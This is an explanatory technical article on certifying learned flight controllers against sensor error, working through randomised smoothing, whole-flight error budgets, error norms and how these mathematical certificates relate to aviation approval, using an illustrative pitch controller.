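# Certified robustness of learned flight controllers to sensor error, and whether it can satisfy aviation assurance

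## What does it mean to certify a learned controller against sensor error?

A flight controller turns sensor readings into commands for an aircraft's control surfaces and engines. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for doing this as explicit equations. In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that are set by a training program. The program often uses reinforcement learning, in which the network repeatedly controls a simulated aircraft and the program adjusts the parameters to raise a numerical score called the reward. The resulting function from readings to commands is called the policy.

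A learned controller relies only on sensor readings, so a stuck vane or a drifting calibration can lead it to issue a command that is wrong for the aircraft's real condition. Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to compute how large an error a controller tolerates before a stated guarantee fails, and they call the result a robustness certificate. The guarantee differs considerably between papers, and some versions have little to do with whether the aircraft stays safe.

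### The closed loop

Let xₜ be the aircraft's true state at time step t, including its attitude, speed and position. Each step runs as follows.

- The sensors deliver yₜ = h(xₜ) + δₜ, where h is what perfect sensors would show and δₜ is the perturbation, the difference between the reading and the truth, whatever its cause.
- The policy π computes a command uₜ = π(yₜ).
- The aircraft moves to its next state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where f stands for the physics, gusts included.

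The unsafe set U contains all unacceptable states. A safety property is the statement that xₜ stays out of U at every step of the flight. The perturbation changes only the observation the policy receives, so the aircraft's motion still depends on its true state.

The running example is a learned pitch controller, with illustrative numbers that describe no real aircraft. It reads the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, 20 times a second for 30 seconds, which makes 600 readings. The wing stalls beyond a critical angle of attack, so the unsafe set is every state with an angle of 15 degrees or more. The controller's command is an elevator setting, sometimes simplified to a choice between nose up, hold and nose down. Some certificates rely on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the controller's input and uses the statistics of its outputs. In the example,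 this noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 degrees.

A small δ can cause a large change in the command. If the policy picks from a list of commands, the network scores each one and the policy takes the highest, so when the top two scores nearly tie, a tiny shift in the reading can change which command it picks. If the command is continuous, each layer of the network can amplify changes in its input, these amplifications multiply, and ordinary training does not limit their product. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a version of this problem in flight control, where neural controllers may switch commands rapidly when the tracking error hovers around zero. Its cases include an F-16 model and a quadrotor.

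A wrong command then changes the system's state, and so every later input. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the main differences between control and image classification, where a mistake has an immediate effect but doesn't change the next picture. Suppose the pitch controller tries to hold 12 degrees and its sensor reads 3 degrees low. At a true 12 degrees, the sensor reads 9, so the controller commands nose up. It keeps doing so, responding correctly to each reading, until the sensor reads 12, when the true angle is 15 and the wing stalls.

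A bound in Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, puts the two effects into one formula. Training of the kind they study counts a cost whenever the vehicle breaks a limit. Let L measure how sharply the policy's choice of command responds to its input, and let ε be the size of a single wrong reading. The expected extra cost is then at most

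2Lε · (pC + γC / (1 − γ)),

where C is the largest cost one step can incur, p is the greatest chance, under any command, that the next state is unsafe, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The first term in the bracket is the immediate harm and the second is everything afterwards. With γ = 0.99 the second term is 99C, while the first can never exceed C. This is a worst-case bound and real losses may be much smaller, but nearly all the room for harm lies downstream of the wrong command.

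In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from runway images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple proportional rule steers it towards the centreline. Together, the network and the rule serve as π. With clean images, earlier analyses guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting points. The researchers then searched for harmful changes to the images, changing no pixel by more than 0.021 in the network's input units. These changes made the aircraft run off the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

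### Three claims that share a name

**The command does not change.** *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this claim for a single reading y as π(y + δ) = π(y) for every perturbation δ up to a certain size. A certified radius is a size for which a method can guarantee this equality.

Certification shows only that a sensor error within the certified radius won't change the policy's command, and that command may be a bad one. Suppose a flaw from training makes the pitch controller strongly favor nose up at a reading of 14 degrees. The certified radius there is large, perhaps 1.5 degrees, because the preference is strong. If the sensor errs by 1 degree, the command remains nose up, as certified, and the aircraft pitches through 15 degrees and stalls.

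If the flight without sensor errors is safe, and the certified radius exceeds the error at every one of the 600 readings, then the controller issues the same commands and the flight with errors is equally safe. If the radius falls short at even one reading, this proof fails. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) make this objection to step-by-step certificates in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and add that many changes of command do no harm. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away. At 4 degrees angle of attack, a switch from hold to nose down for a twentieth of a second is probably just as harmless.

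**The expected reward stays above a floor.** Kumar and colleagues certify that no permitted sequence of sensor errors can push the expected total reward for a whole run below a stated number, although individual commands may change. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reports that existing methods still focus mainly on expected reward.

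A controller's expected score can be high even if it occasionally fails disastrously. Suppose the pitch controller earns one point per reading until it stalls, up to a maximum of 600. A certified floor of 594 on its expected score still allows one flight in a hundred to stall at the very start. Li and colleagues address this by certifying an average that penalises variation between runs. This gives rare bad runs more weight, but the result is still a bound on an average.

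The larger gap is that reward and safety can move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots to earn reward while respecting limits, then introduced errors into their readings. In one task, a car earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost if it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit. With clean readings, the trained policy averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. They then chose errors of at most 0.05 per observed value to *raise* the reward. It rose to 625, and the cost rose to 184, because the errors led the policy to drive in the fast, prohibited way it had been trained to avoid. A certificate that the reward would not fall below 550 would still have held. The result is from 2022 and used simple simulated robots, but *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan,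 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that safety can fail with no drop in reward.

If the designer sets the reward to one for a flight that never enters U and zero for any other flight, a lower bound on the expected reward is also a lower bound on the probability of a safe flight. Most published reward certificates concern game scores and benchmark tasks, so a reader has to check what the reward measured.

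**The aircraft never enters the unsafe set.** Only this claim is a safety property. It requires xₜ to stay outside U at every step, for every permitted sequence of perturbations, so proving it involves modeling the physics f as well as the network. Rober and colleagues prove such a claim for their taxiing aircraft after adding a filter that overrides dangerous steering commands. The proof assumes bounds on the network's ordinary estimation error and on the size of the attack.

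A safety property needs careful wording because a useless policy can satisfy it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can record zero violations by ending every run immediately. The paper counts a run as failed if it breaks a limit or does not complete its task. For the pitch controller, the corresponding property is 30 full seconds of flight below 15 degrees.

### How large is an error?

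Every certificate covers perturbations up to some size. The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, which is the rule for reducing a list of errors to one number, and three norms are common.

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. It acts as a measure of total energy (strictly, its square does).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single error.
- The L0 norm is the number of entries that are wrong at all, however wrong they are. At a single instant it counts faulty sensor channels.

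A method can apply a norm to the readings at one instant or to all the readings of a flight strung together. The second option looks like this for the pitch controller:

| Error over the 600 readings | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading wrong by 2.45° | 2.45° | 2.45° | 1 |
| Every reading wrong by 0.1° | 2.45° | 0.1° | 600 |
| One second (20 readings) wrong by 2° | 8.9° | 2° | 20 |

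Under the L2 norm, a single spike and a faint permanent offset are equally large. Under one of the other two norms the spike is much larger, and under the other the offset is. A certified radius of "1 degree" therefore means little without the norm and the period it covers. Wu and colleagues apply the L2 limit separately to each time step. Kumar and colleagues set one L2 limit for the entire run, called an episode budget, which an adversary may spread evenly or use all at once.

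Everett and colleagues give each input its own error limit because a controller's inputs can mix positions, angles and torques. They note that a single limit makes sense for pixels, which share a scale. A pitch controller that also read airspeed would need separate limits, since degrees and knots are not comparable.

A norm also does not specify how the error may change over time. Motivated by calibration drift and sensor degradation, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, compute how far a sensor's behaviour may depart from its model before a policy's expected value drops below a threshold. They solve the problem separately for a departure that stays fixed throughout a run and for one that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The second kind includes the first as a special case, so a guarantee against it is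 stronger, and the tolerated departure is equal or smaller.

### Testing, attack search and certification

Testing means flying the controller in a simulator with random sensor errors and counting failures. Suppose the pitch controller completes 1,000 independent simulated flights without a stall. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial calculation, then gives 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. GS and colleagues build their method on this bound, repeat the calculation over a grid of noise levels, and call the output a certificate. It is a legitimate statistical guarantee, but only for noise like the noise they sampled. If the noise generator never produces a steady 3-degree offset, the 1,000 flights give no evidence about how the controller handles one.

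Much of the evidence on learned flight control is of this sort or weaker. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a controller aiming for an angle of attack of 20 degrees, with varied starting speeds, angles and rotation rates. The paper describes these trials as an empirical check, not a formal reachability analysis, which would compute every state the aircraft could get into.

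Attack search deliberately looks for the worst error, usually by following the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. If it finds an error that causes a stall, the controller does not tolerate errors of that size. If it finds none, the search may have missed one. Liu and colleagues ran several attacks on the same car with the same 0.05 limit. An improved version of a standard attack raised the average cost only to 3.7, while the reward-raising attack raised it to 184. With only the first attack, the policy would have seemed fairly robust.

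Certification provides a guarantee that covers every perturbation in the permitted set, including those nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing does this by sampling, so its guarantee comes with a confidence level, while formal verification uses proof. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the controller's tolerance, and a certificate sets a lower one. If an attack stalls the aircraft with errors of 2 degrees, and a certificate rules out a stall for errors up to 0.4 degrees in the same norm, the real tolerance lies between those values. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the policy is fragile, or only that the certification method gives a loose bound.

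In aviation, "certification" has an older meaning. An authority such as EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, examines the evidence for an aircraft or component and decides whether it meets the rules. Authorities were approving autopilots long before neural networks had robustness certificates, and a theorem about a network does not oblige them to approve it. Machine-learning papers sometimes use the word in both senses. GS and colleagues, whose main industrial example is radio networks, say a policy is certified both when they compute a bound and when a client or regulator accepts the product. Below, "certificate" and "certified" have the mathematical sense, and "approval" means the authority's decision.

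## How does randomised smoothing certify a single control decision?

Randomised smoothing turns a trained network, the base policy, into a second controller called the smoothed policy. For each reading, the smoothed policy runs the base policy on many copies with fresh Gaussian noise added to each, then issues the most common command. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the reading can move before the most common command can change. They worked with image classifiers, but the proof holds for any function that receives the noisy input, so it covers any controller that picks from a list of commands. The guarantee applies only if the aircraft flies the smoothed policy rather than the base policy.

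### From a vote to a radius

Suppose the pitch controller reads 9 degrees, and smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 degrees to copies of that reading. The base policy commands nose up for 90% of the noisy copies, hold for 8% and nose down for 2%. Let pA be the share of the most common command (90%) and pB the share of the second most common (8%). If the reading moves by δ, the noisy copies are centred on 9 + δ degrees, and the shares change.

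The shares at 9 degrees don't determine the shares at 9 + δ, because many different base policies would produce the same 90%. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst such policy, which gives nose up 90% of the vote now and as little as possible after the move. It should command nose up at the noisy readings where the density after the move, divided by the density before it, is lowest. At a noisy reading z, this ratio is proportional to exp(δz/σ²), which grows steadily in the direction of the move. For an upward move, the worst policy therefore commands nose up at every reading below some cut-off and something else above it. This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. With several sensor channels, the cut-off becomes a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

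Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the move δ.

- Before the move, a share pA of the noisy readings lies below the cut-off, so the cut-off sits σΦ⁻¹(pA) above the reading. For 90%, that is 0.64 degrees.
- After the move, the centre of the noise is closer to the cut-off by ‖δ‖, and the winner keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote.
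- By the mirror image of the same argument, the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

The winner is safe while its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest possible share. This holds for every ‖δ‖ below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With shares of 90% and 8%, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.41) = 0.67 degrees. In flight the controller has only the faulty reading, but the smoothed command is the same everywhere within R of that reading. If the error is smaller than R, the true angle would therefore have produced the same command.

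R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any move larger than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base policy with the same shares whose vote flips, so certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the network. The formula also assumes that the noise has the same strength in every channel. A controller that also read airspeed would need its inputs rescaled first, for the reason Everett and colleagues gave for setting separate error limits.

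### Why sampling caps the radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two stages. They run the network on about 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning command, then on a much larger fresh batch to count how often that command appears. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upward, because the command was chosen for appearing most often in it. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound on pA, using a binomial method like the Clopper–Pearson bound for simulated flights. They also replace pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(pA).

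A batch of n samples gives the largest R when all the samples agree. The lower bound on pA is then α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.993 and R is 2.46σ, or 1.2 degrees for the pitch controller.

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on pA | R | R for the pitch controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75° |
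| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23° |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60° |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17° |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before, because the tail of a Gaussian thins out quickly. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all agreeing. The cap is the same however good the controller is. Even a policy that commands nose up at every reading, and so tolerates any error, is certified only up to 1.23 degrees with 1,000 samples.

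A less extreme base policy has a single switching point, commanding nose up below 11 degrees and hold above. At a reading of 9 degrees, its true tolerance is 2 degrees. Smoothing doesn't alter this policy, and the formula would return 2 degrees if the probabilities were exact. With 1,000 samples, it returns at most 1.23 degrees.

Disagreement among the outputs reduces the radius more. If the controller outputs nose up for 990 of the 1,000 samples, the bound on pA falls to about 0.976 and the radius to just under 1 degree, a fifth smaller than if all 1,000 outputs were nose up.

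The value of α also applies to one reading at a time. Over the 600 readings of the example flight, α = 0.001 allows up to 0.6 wrong certificates on average. Dividing α by 600 limits the chance of any wrong certificate during the flight to 0.001, and with 1,000 unanimous samples the cap on the radius drops only to 1.11 degrees. Enlarging the radius is much harder than raising the confidence. The stall in the earlier example came from a sensor reading 3 degrees low, an error larger than any row of the table covers.

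### Scores instead of votes

Many reinforcement-learning controllers compute a Q-value for each possible command and choose the command with the highest. The Q-value estimates the total future reward after issuing that command. Wu and colleagues smooth these values by averaging each command's Q-value over the noisy copies, and the smoothed policy issues the command with the highest average.

The Neyman–Pearson argument holds for any function whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a vote share is only a special case. Wu and colleagues rescale the averages to that interval using the lowest and highest values the network can produce, V_min and V_max. If q₁ and q₂ are the rescaled averages of the best and second-best commands, the certified radius at that state is

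r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The pitch controller that earns one point per reading has possible values from 0 to 600. If nose up averages 420 and hold averages 300, these rescale to 0.7 and 0.5, and r is 0.13 degrees. If the network's outputs always stay between 240 and 480, the same averages rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and r rises to 0.34 degrees. The radius therefore depends heavily on the output range, which nobody knows in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate this range from a finite set of states and clip any output outside it. Clipping keeps the formula valid, but if the estimated ceiling is too low, two commands of different value can both be clipped to that ceiling and look equally good.

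Sampling also reduces the certified radius more for scores than for votes. The binomial bound no longer applies, so the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the average of any quantity with a known range. With 1,000 samples and an error rate of 0.001 for each average, the inequality leaves a margin of about 5.9% of the range. In the example with values from 0 to 600, this margin shrinks the radius from 0.13 to 0.05 degrees. The cap on the radius is also lower, at 1.57σ compared with 2.46σ for votes.

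Wu and colleagues applied this to nine training methods on two Atari games, a highway driving simulator and a cart balancing a pole. In Pong the radius rises and falls in a regular cycle during play. A controller therefore has no single certified radius, and quoting its average over a flight would hide the moments when it is most exposed. (The same paper bounds total reward, which is a claim about many steps.)

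### Continuous commands

An elevator setting is usually a continuous number, so noisy copies rarely produce the same command and a vote is meaningless. Percentile smoothing, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2020, outputs the median of the sampled commands instead. The guarantee comes from applying the earlier argument to the statement "the command is at most t" for every t. If the sensor error is at most ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the commands sampled at the present reading.

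For a sensor error of up to 0.5 degrees, or 1σ, the smoothed command stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the controller's commands under the added noise. If those are 2 and 5 degrees of elevator, no such error can push the smoothed command outside that range. This is weaker than a guarantee that the command won't change, and someone still has to show that every setting between 2 and 5 degrees is acceptable.

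The number of samples also limits the size of the error this method can cover. For an error of 1.23 degrees, the upper limit is the 99.3rd percentile, and the largest of 1,000 samples is barely enough to bound it with 99.9% confidence. For larger errors, 1,000 samples give no upper limit at that confidence.

### Passing the uncertainty to a robust controller

In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) pass such a range to a conventional adaptive controller, which steers the vehicle. Their network uses a camera image of the road to estimate cornering stiffness, which describes how much sideways force the tyres deliver for a given slip. Smoothing certifies a range of possible stiffness values, and the controller uses control theory to choose a speed and control settings that keep the vehicle stable for every value in that range.

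In one version, the network picks a road or weather label, and each label stands for a range of stiffness. The certificate allows the label to change, as long as the new label is a safe substitute. Mistaking sun for snow, for example, only makes the car slow down. Each label has a list of safe substitutes, and pB is the share of the most common *unsafe* label. The same idea would help the pitch controller. Suppose that at a reading of 12 degrees the shares are 60% nose down, 35% hold and 5% nose up, and only nose up is dangerous. The radius for an unchanged command is 0.16 degrees, while the radius for avoiding nose up is 0.47 degrees.

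In the other version, the network estimates the stiffness directly and percentile smoothing supplies the range. The researchers tested both versions on three sets of driving images, one from the Carla simulator and two from real roads (RTK and RobotCar). An attack altered the images to make the road look grippier than it was, which makes the controller drive too fast. They scored the result for instability, with 0 meaning stable.

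| What the network outputs | No attack | Attack, no protection | Attack, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness value, all three image sets | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Label, Carla | 0 | 200 | 6.36 |
| Label, RTK | 0 | 37.50 | 18.99 |
| Label, RobotCar | 0 | 61.50 | 6.82 |

The label figures are for the best of three noise levels on each dataset. On Carla, the strongest noise left an instability of 25, compared with 6.36 at the best level.

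Smoothing clearly helps, and with direct stiffness estimates it removed the instability altogether. It is harder to tell how much of this the certificate explains. Yang and colleagues give the attack a size of 255 and list certified radii between 0.55 and 2.26 without relating the two scales, so the attacks may have been far outside the certified range. The images also came from fixed collections, so a bad steering decision never affected the next image. The "true" stiffness was the midpoint of a range assigned to each weather or road type, not a measurement.

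Under the theorem for direct estimates, the vehicle stays stable under image changes of any size if the network's error on clean images never exceeds a known amount β and the controller always has a safe option. As stated, the theorem also computes the range from the clean image, which a vehicle under attack doesn't have. This can be fixed by using the altered image instead. Percentiles computed from it enclose the clean median, so widening that range by β at both ends is enough to capture the true value. The car meets the second condition by slowing down as the permitted change grows and the range widens, and in the limit it stops. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping, so a designer who used this scheme would have to show that some flyable setting remains safe for the widest range the certificate can return.

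### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

A quadrotor facing a pillar can pass on the left or the right. If sensor noise makes the policy switch between the two, averaging the sampled commands steers the quadrotor straight into the pillar. This is the main objection to smoothing continuous commands. Voting over a list of commands avoids this problem because the winning command is always one that the base policy produced.

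*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) addresses this by averaging only similar commands. The method runs the policy on noisy copies as before and sorts the outputs into clusters, which for the quadrotor would be "left" and "right". It discards the outliers in each cluster, averages the rest, and picks one cluster's average at random, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. To certify the decision, it draws a box around most of each cluster and computes a minimum probability that the issued command lands in one of the boxes, for every sensor error up to a chosen size. The bound comes from applying the shift formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± ‖δ‖/σ) to each cluster's share of the samples.

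Clustered smoothing was tested on a simulated quadrotor flying among 14 obstacles in random wind, using a reinforcement-learning policy that can propose two different manoeuvres at once. Each flight began at a point where the quadrotor could go round either way. The comparison method was trimmed smoothing, which drops the most extreme fifth of the samples at each end and averages the rest. In 100 flights with unaltered sensor readings, the base policy crashed 36 times, trimmed smoothing 41 times and clustered smoothing 10 times.

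The difference between 36 and 41 could easily be chance, so this run shows that plain averaging failed to help, but not that it did harm. The drop from 41 to 10 is far too large to be chance. It is a 76% reduction, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 90%. The readings in this run had no sensor error, so the improvement over the base policy is not mainly due to better tolerance of it. The base policy draws its commands at random around each manoeuvre, and averaging within a cluster removes much of that scatter. In a separate test, the researchers corrupted the readings, recomputing the most harmful change at every step. Clustered smoothing kept its performance up to larger attacks than either alternative.

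A second experiment, on traffic, supports the same conclusion. A car waits at a junction and goes if the predicted probability that the oncoming driver will stay put is above 95%. In 200 recorded cases, the predictions led both cars to go 16.5% of the time with trimmed smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clustering.

So clustering answers the objection as it was posed, but the certificate is limited. As Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge, it covers the controller's output at each time step, so it does not prevent the quadrotor from choosing left at one step and right at the next. The boxes enclose the commands the policy tends to give, whether or not those commands are safe. The theorem also requires the same clusters for every reading within the radius, but the algorithm builds them around whichever reading it receives. The guaranteed probability can fall as the number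 of clusters grows, so the guarantee tends to be weakest where the policy has the most options.

### What smoothing costs

The cap on the radius is a multiple of σ, so adding noise raises the cap, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this loss on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, on their scale for pixel values, the smoothed classifier was right on 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images. Large photographs are a favourable case because the subject stays recognisable under heavy noise spread over many pixels, a redundancy that a single angle-of-attack reading lacks.

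A controller loses fine detail when it is smoothed. Suppose the base policy commands hold within 0.2 degrees of its target angle, nose up below that band and nose down above it. When the aircraft is exactly on target and σ = 0.5 degrees, only 31% of the noisy copies land in the band, and the other two commands get 34.5% each. The smoothed policy therefore never holds, but alternates between nose up and nose down around the target, where the certified radius is also close to zero. The loss was much smaller in the road experiment. With direct stiffness estimates, the car's permitted speed fell by about 1% even at the strongest noise.

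A network trained only on clean data tends to give erratic answers to noisy inputs, which leaves pA low and the radius small. The usual remedy is to train it on noisy inputs too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes training more demanding and can lower accuracy on clean data. The need for noisy training also means that engineers can rarely add smoothing to a finished controller.

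The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the leading command isn't clearly ahead in the vote. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per image and 1% with 10,000. A well-chosen sensor error slightly smaller than the certified radius can make it abstain often, because the error pushes the leading command's share of the vote down towards a half. Unlike an image classifier, a flight controller has to send a command to the elevator, so it needs a fallback, such as repeating the last command. The certificate doesn't show that this fallback is safe.

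At 20 readings a second, with 1,000 noisy copies per reading, smoothing also requires 20,000 runs of the network every second. That is plausible for a small pitch controller but much harder for one that processes camera images. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photograph with only 100 copies, and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. Lin and colleagues replace most of the repeated runs with a calculation based on a single pass through the network, and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small computers of the Raspberry Pi class. Their calculation treats the network as linear around the input and its noisy outputs as Gaussian. The original proof needed neither assumption, so the faster certificate can be trusted only as far as those approximations hold. Whether an authority would approve commands chosen by random sampling on board is a separate question.

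## How can the guarantee cover a whole flight?

Single-step radii cover a whole flight only if every radius exceeds the sensor error. Suppose the radius is 0.5 degrees at every reading of an error-free flight except at second 12, where it is 0.1. A sensor error of 0.2 degrees at that moment may change the command from hold to nose up. The aircraft would then leave the error-free path, and the remaining 360 radii, which were computed for readings on that path, would no longer apply.

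The proof of Cohen and colleagues can't be applied once to the whole flight by treating the 600 readings as one long input and "safe" or "stalled" as the output. The proof compares two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, one of them moved by a fixed amount. In a closed loop, the amount can depend on the noise. For example, an adversary could see the noise on the first reading and add an error to the second only if that noise was positive. Half of the cloud would then move and half would stay where it was, so the result wouldn't be the shifted Gaussian that the proof requires.

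An adversary of this kind is called adaptive, but errors can be adaptive without an attacker. For example, if a worn vane is less accurate at steeper angles, its error depends on the aircraft's angle, which depends on earlier commands and therefore on earlier noise.

### The episode budget

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that holds against adaptive errors for a method they call Policy Smoothing. At each step, the controller adds one fresh draw of Gaussian noise to the reading, runs the base policy once and issues the resulting command. Because it doesn't take a vote, the pitch controller runs its network 20 times a second instead of 20,000. The method also never abstains or averages a left turn with a right turn. The statistics come from counting, on the ground, how many noisy flights end well.

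The limit on sensor error is the episode budget B:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ₆₀₀‖²) ≤ B.

In dividing it up, the adversary may use everything that has happened so far, including past noise, but it must choose each error before the controller draws the noise for that reading. Let p be the probability that a flight is safe with the smoothing noise and no sensor error. Then, for every sequence of errors within the budget,

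probability of a safe flight ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the formula for one decision, with the share of flights in place of the share of votes. It doesn't include the number of steps or the physics of the aircraft.

### Why adapting does not help the adversary

The proof rests on what Kumar and colleagues call the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing its errors at random, because always making the most harmful of those choices does at least as much damage. They then show that no deterministic adversary can push the guaranteed probability lower than one that uses all of B on the first reading and adds no error afterwards. That adversary shifts a Gaussian by a fixed amount, so the ordinary lemma applies to it.

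*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a later proof of a more general bound, which makes the reason easier to see. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case depends only on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a given flight record is with and without the errors. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum over steps, and each term is that step's error times its noise, divided by σ². The adversary fixes each error before that step's noise is drawn, so each term is Gaussian with a variance already known, ‖δₜ‖²/σ². If the adversary uses its whole budget, these variances add up to B²/σ², however it divided the budget and whatever it learned during the flight. The ratio therefore has the same distribution for every such strategy, and so the worst case is also the same.

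Kumar and colleagues also construct an environment and a policy that exactly attain the bound, which shows that it cannot be improved without further assumptions. In such a worst case, the outcome of the whole flight depends on whether the first noisy reading falls below some threshold. A real aircraft can usually recover from one bad elevator command lasting a twentieth of a second, so its true chance of a safe flight under sensor error is probably well above the guaranteed minimum. Guaranteeing a higher chance would require a model of how the aircraft responds.

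### From reward to safety

The paper is about reward, but its theorem covers any yes-or-no question about the full record of a run. In one of the paper's tests, the question is whether the player wins a round of Pong. In another, it is whether a car with a weak engine reaches the top of a hill in time. For the pitch controller, the question is whether it completes the flight without a stall.

Suppose at least 99.9% of noisy flights are safe. (About 3,000 simulated flights without a stall would establish this with 95% confidence.) If the requirement under sensor error is 90%, the largest budget that meets it is

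B = σ(Φ⁻¹(0.999) − Φ⁻¹(0.9)) = σ(3.09 − 1.28) = 1.81σ,

which is 0.9 degrees when σ is 0.5.

| Total sensor error B | Guaranteed share of safe flights |
|---|---|
| 0° | 99.9% |
| 0.25° | 99.5% |
| 0.5° | 98.2% |
| 0.9° | 90% |
| 1.5° | 54% |
| 2° | 18% |

The error budget of 0.9 degrees covers the whole flight. A single reading that is wrong by 0.9 degrees uses all of it, and so does an error of 0.037 degrees on every reading. By comparison, the vote with 1,000 unanimous samples certified errors of up to 1.23 degrees at a single reading. Under the whole-flight certificate, the failure rate can also rise from 0.1% to 10%. Limiting the failure rate to 1% would reduce the budget to 0.38 degrees.

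More noise raises B in proportion to σ if p stays the same, but p usually changes because the controller has to fly on noisy readings for all 30 seconds.

The theorem holds for any physics, but p comes from counting flights. If those flights were simulated, the certificate applies to the simulated aircraft. The simulator can include the sensor's ordinary noise, and the budget then covers only errors beyond that noise. The theorem also covers controllers that remember old readings. Kumar and colleagues add noise to each frame once, when it arrives, and keep the noisy version in memory, so an error in that frame counts against the budget only once, even if it affects several commands.

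### Putting a floor under a score

Scores with many possible values need an extra step. Kumar and colleagues estimate, for every score x, the probability that a run scores at least x. They lower each probability with the formula above and add up the results to get a floor on the average score. The estimates must all hold at once, so the researchers subtract the same safety margin from each, 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 runs at 95% confidence.

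That margin weakens the guarantee considerably when the success rate is near 100%. Suppose the pitch controller, earning one point per reading, scores the full 600 in all 10,000 noisy flights. The margin lowers the guaranteed probability of a full score to 98.6%, and a sensor-error budget of 1.81σ lowers it to 66%, which guarantees an average of at least 393 points. If we certify only whether the flight was completed, we can use the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound. The guaranteed probability of completion is then 99.97% before sensor error and 94.7% after it, which implies an average of at least 568 points. For a safety property, the yes-or-no certificate is both more relevant and stronger.

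The 2021 experiments used four small benchmarks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Mountain Car, one round of Pong, and 250 steps of the road-crossing game Freeway. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed policy's certified minimum score was higher than the score an ordinary policy achieved under attack, so the guarantee was meaningful, at least for runs of this length. One round of Pong takes about 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates did not scale with the length of a full game. Part of the difficulty is that the tolerated total error is fixed, but if every reading is wrong by the same amount, the total error grows with the square root of the number of readings.

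They also attacked the smoothed policies, which performed much better than the certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

### Searching every possible flight

Wu and colleagues published two other ways to bound the score in the same year. Both start from a limit ε on the error at each step. Their global smoothing treats the whole run as one long input. H errors of size at most ε have a total L2 norm of at most ε√H, which is 24.5ε for 600 readings. This method is conservative because it also covers a single error of 24.5ε, which the limit at each step rules out.

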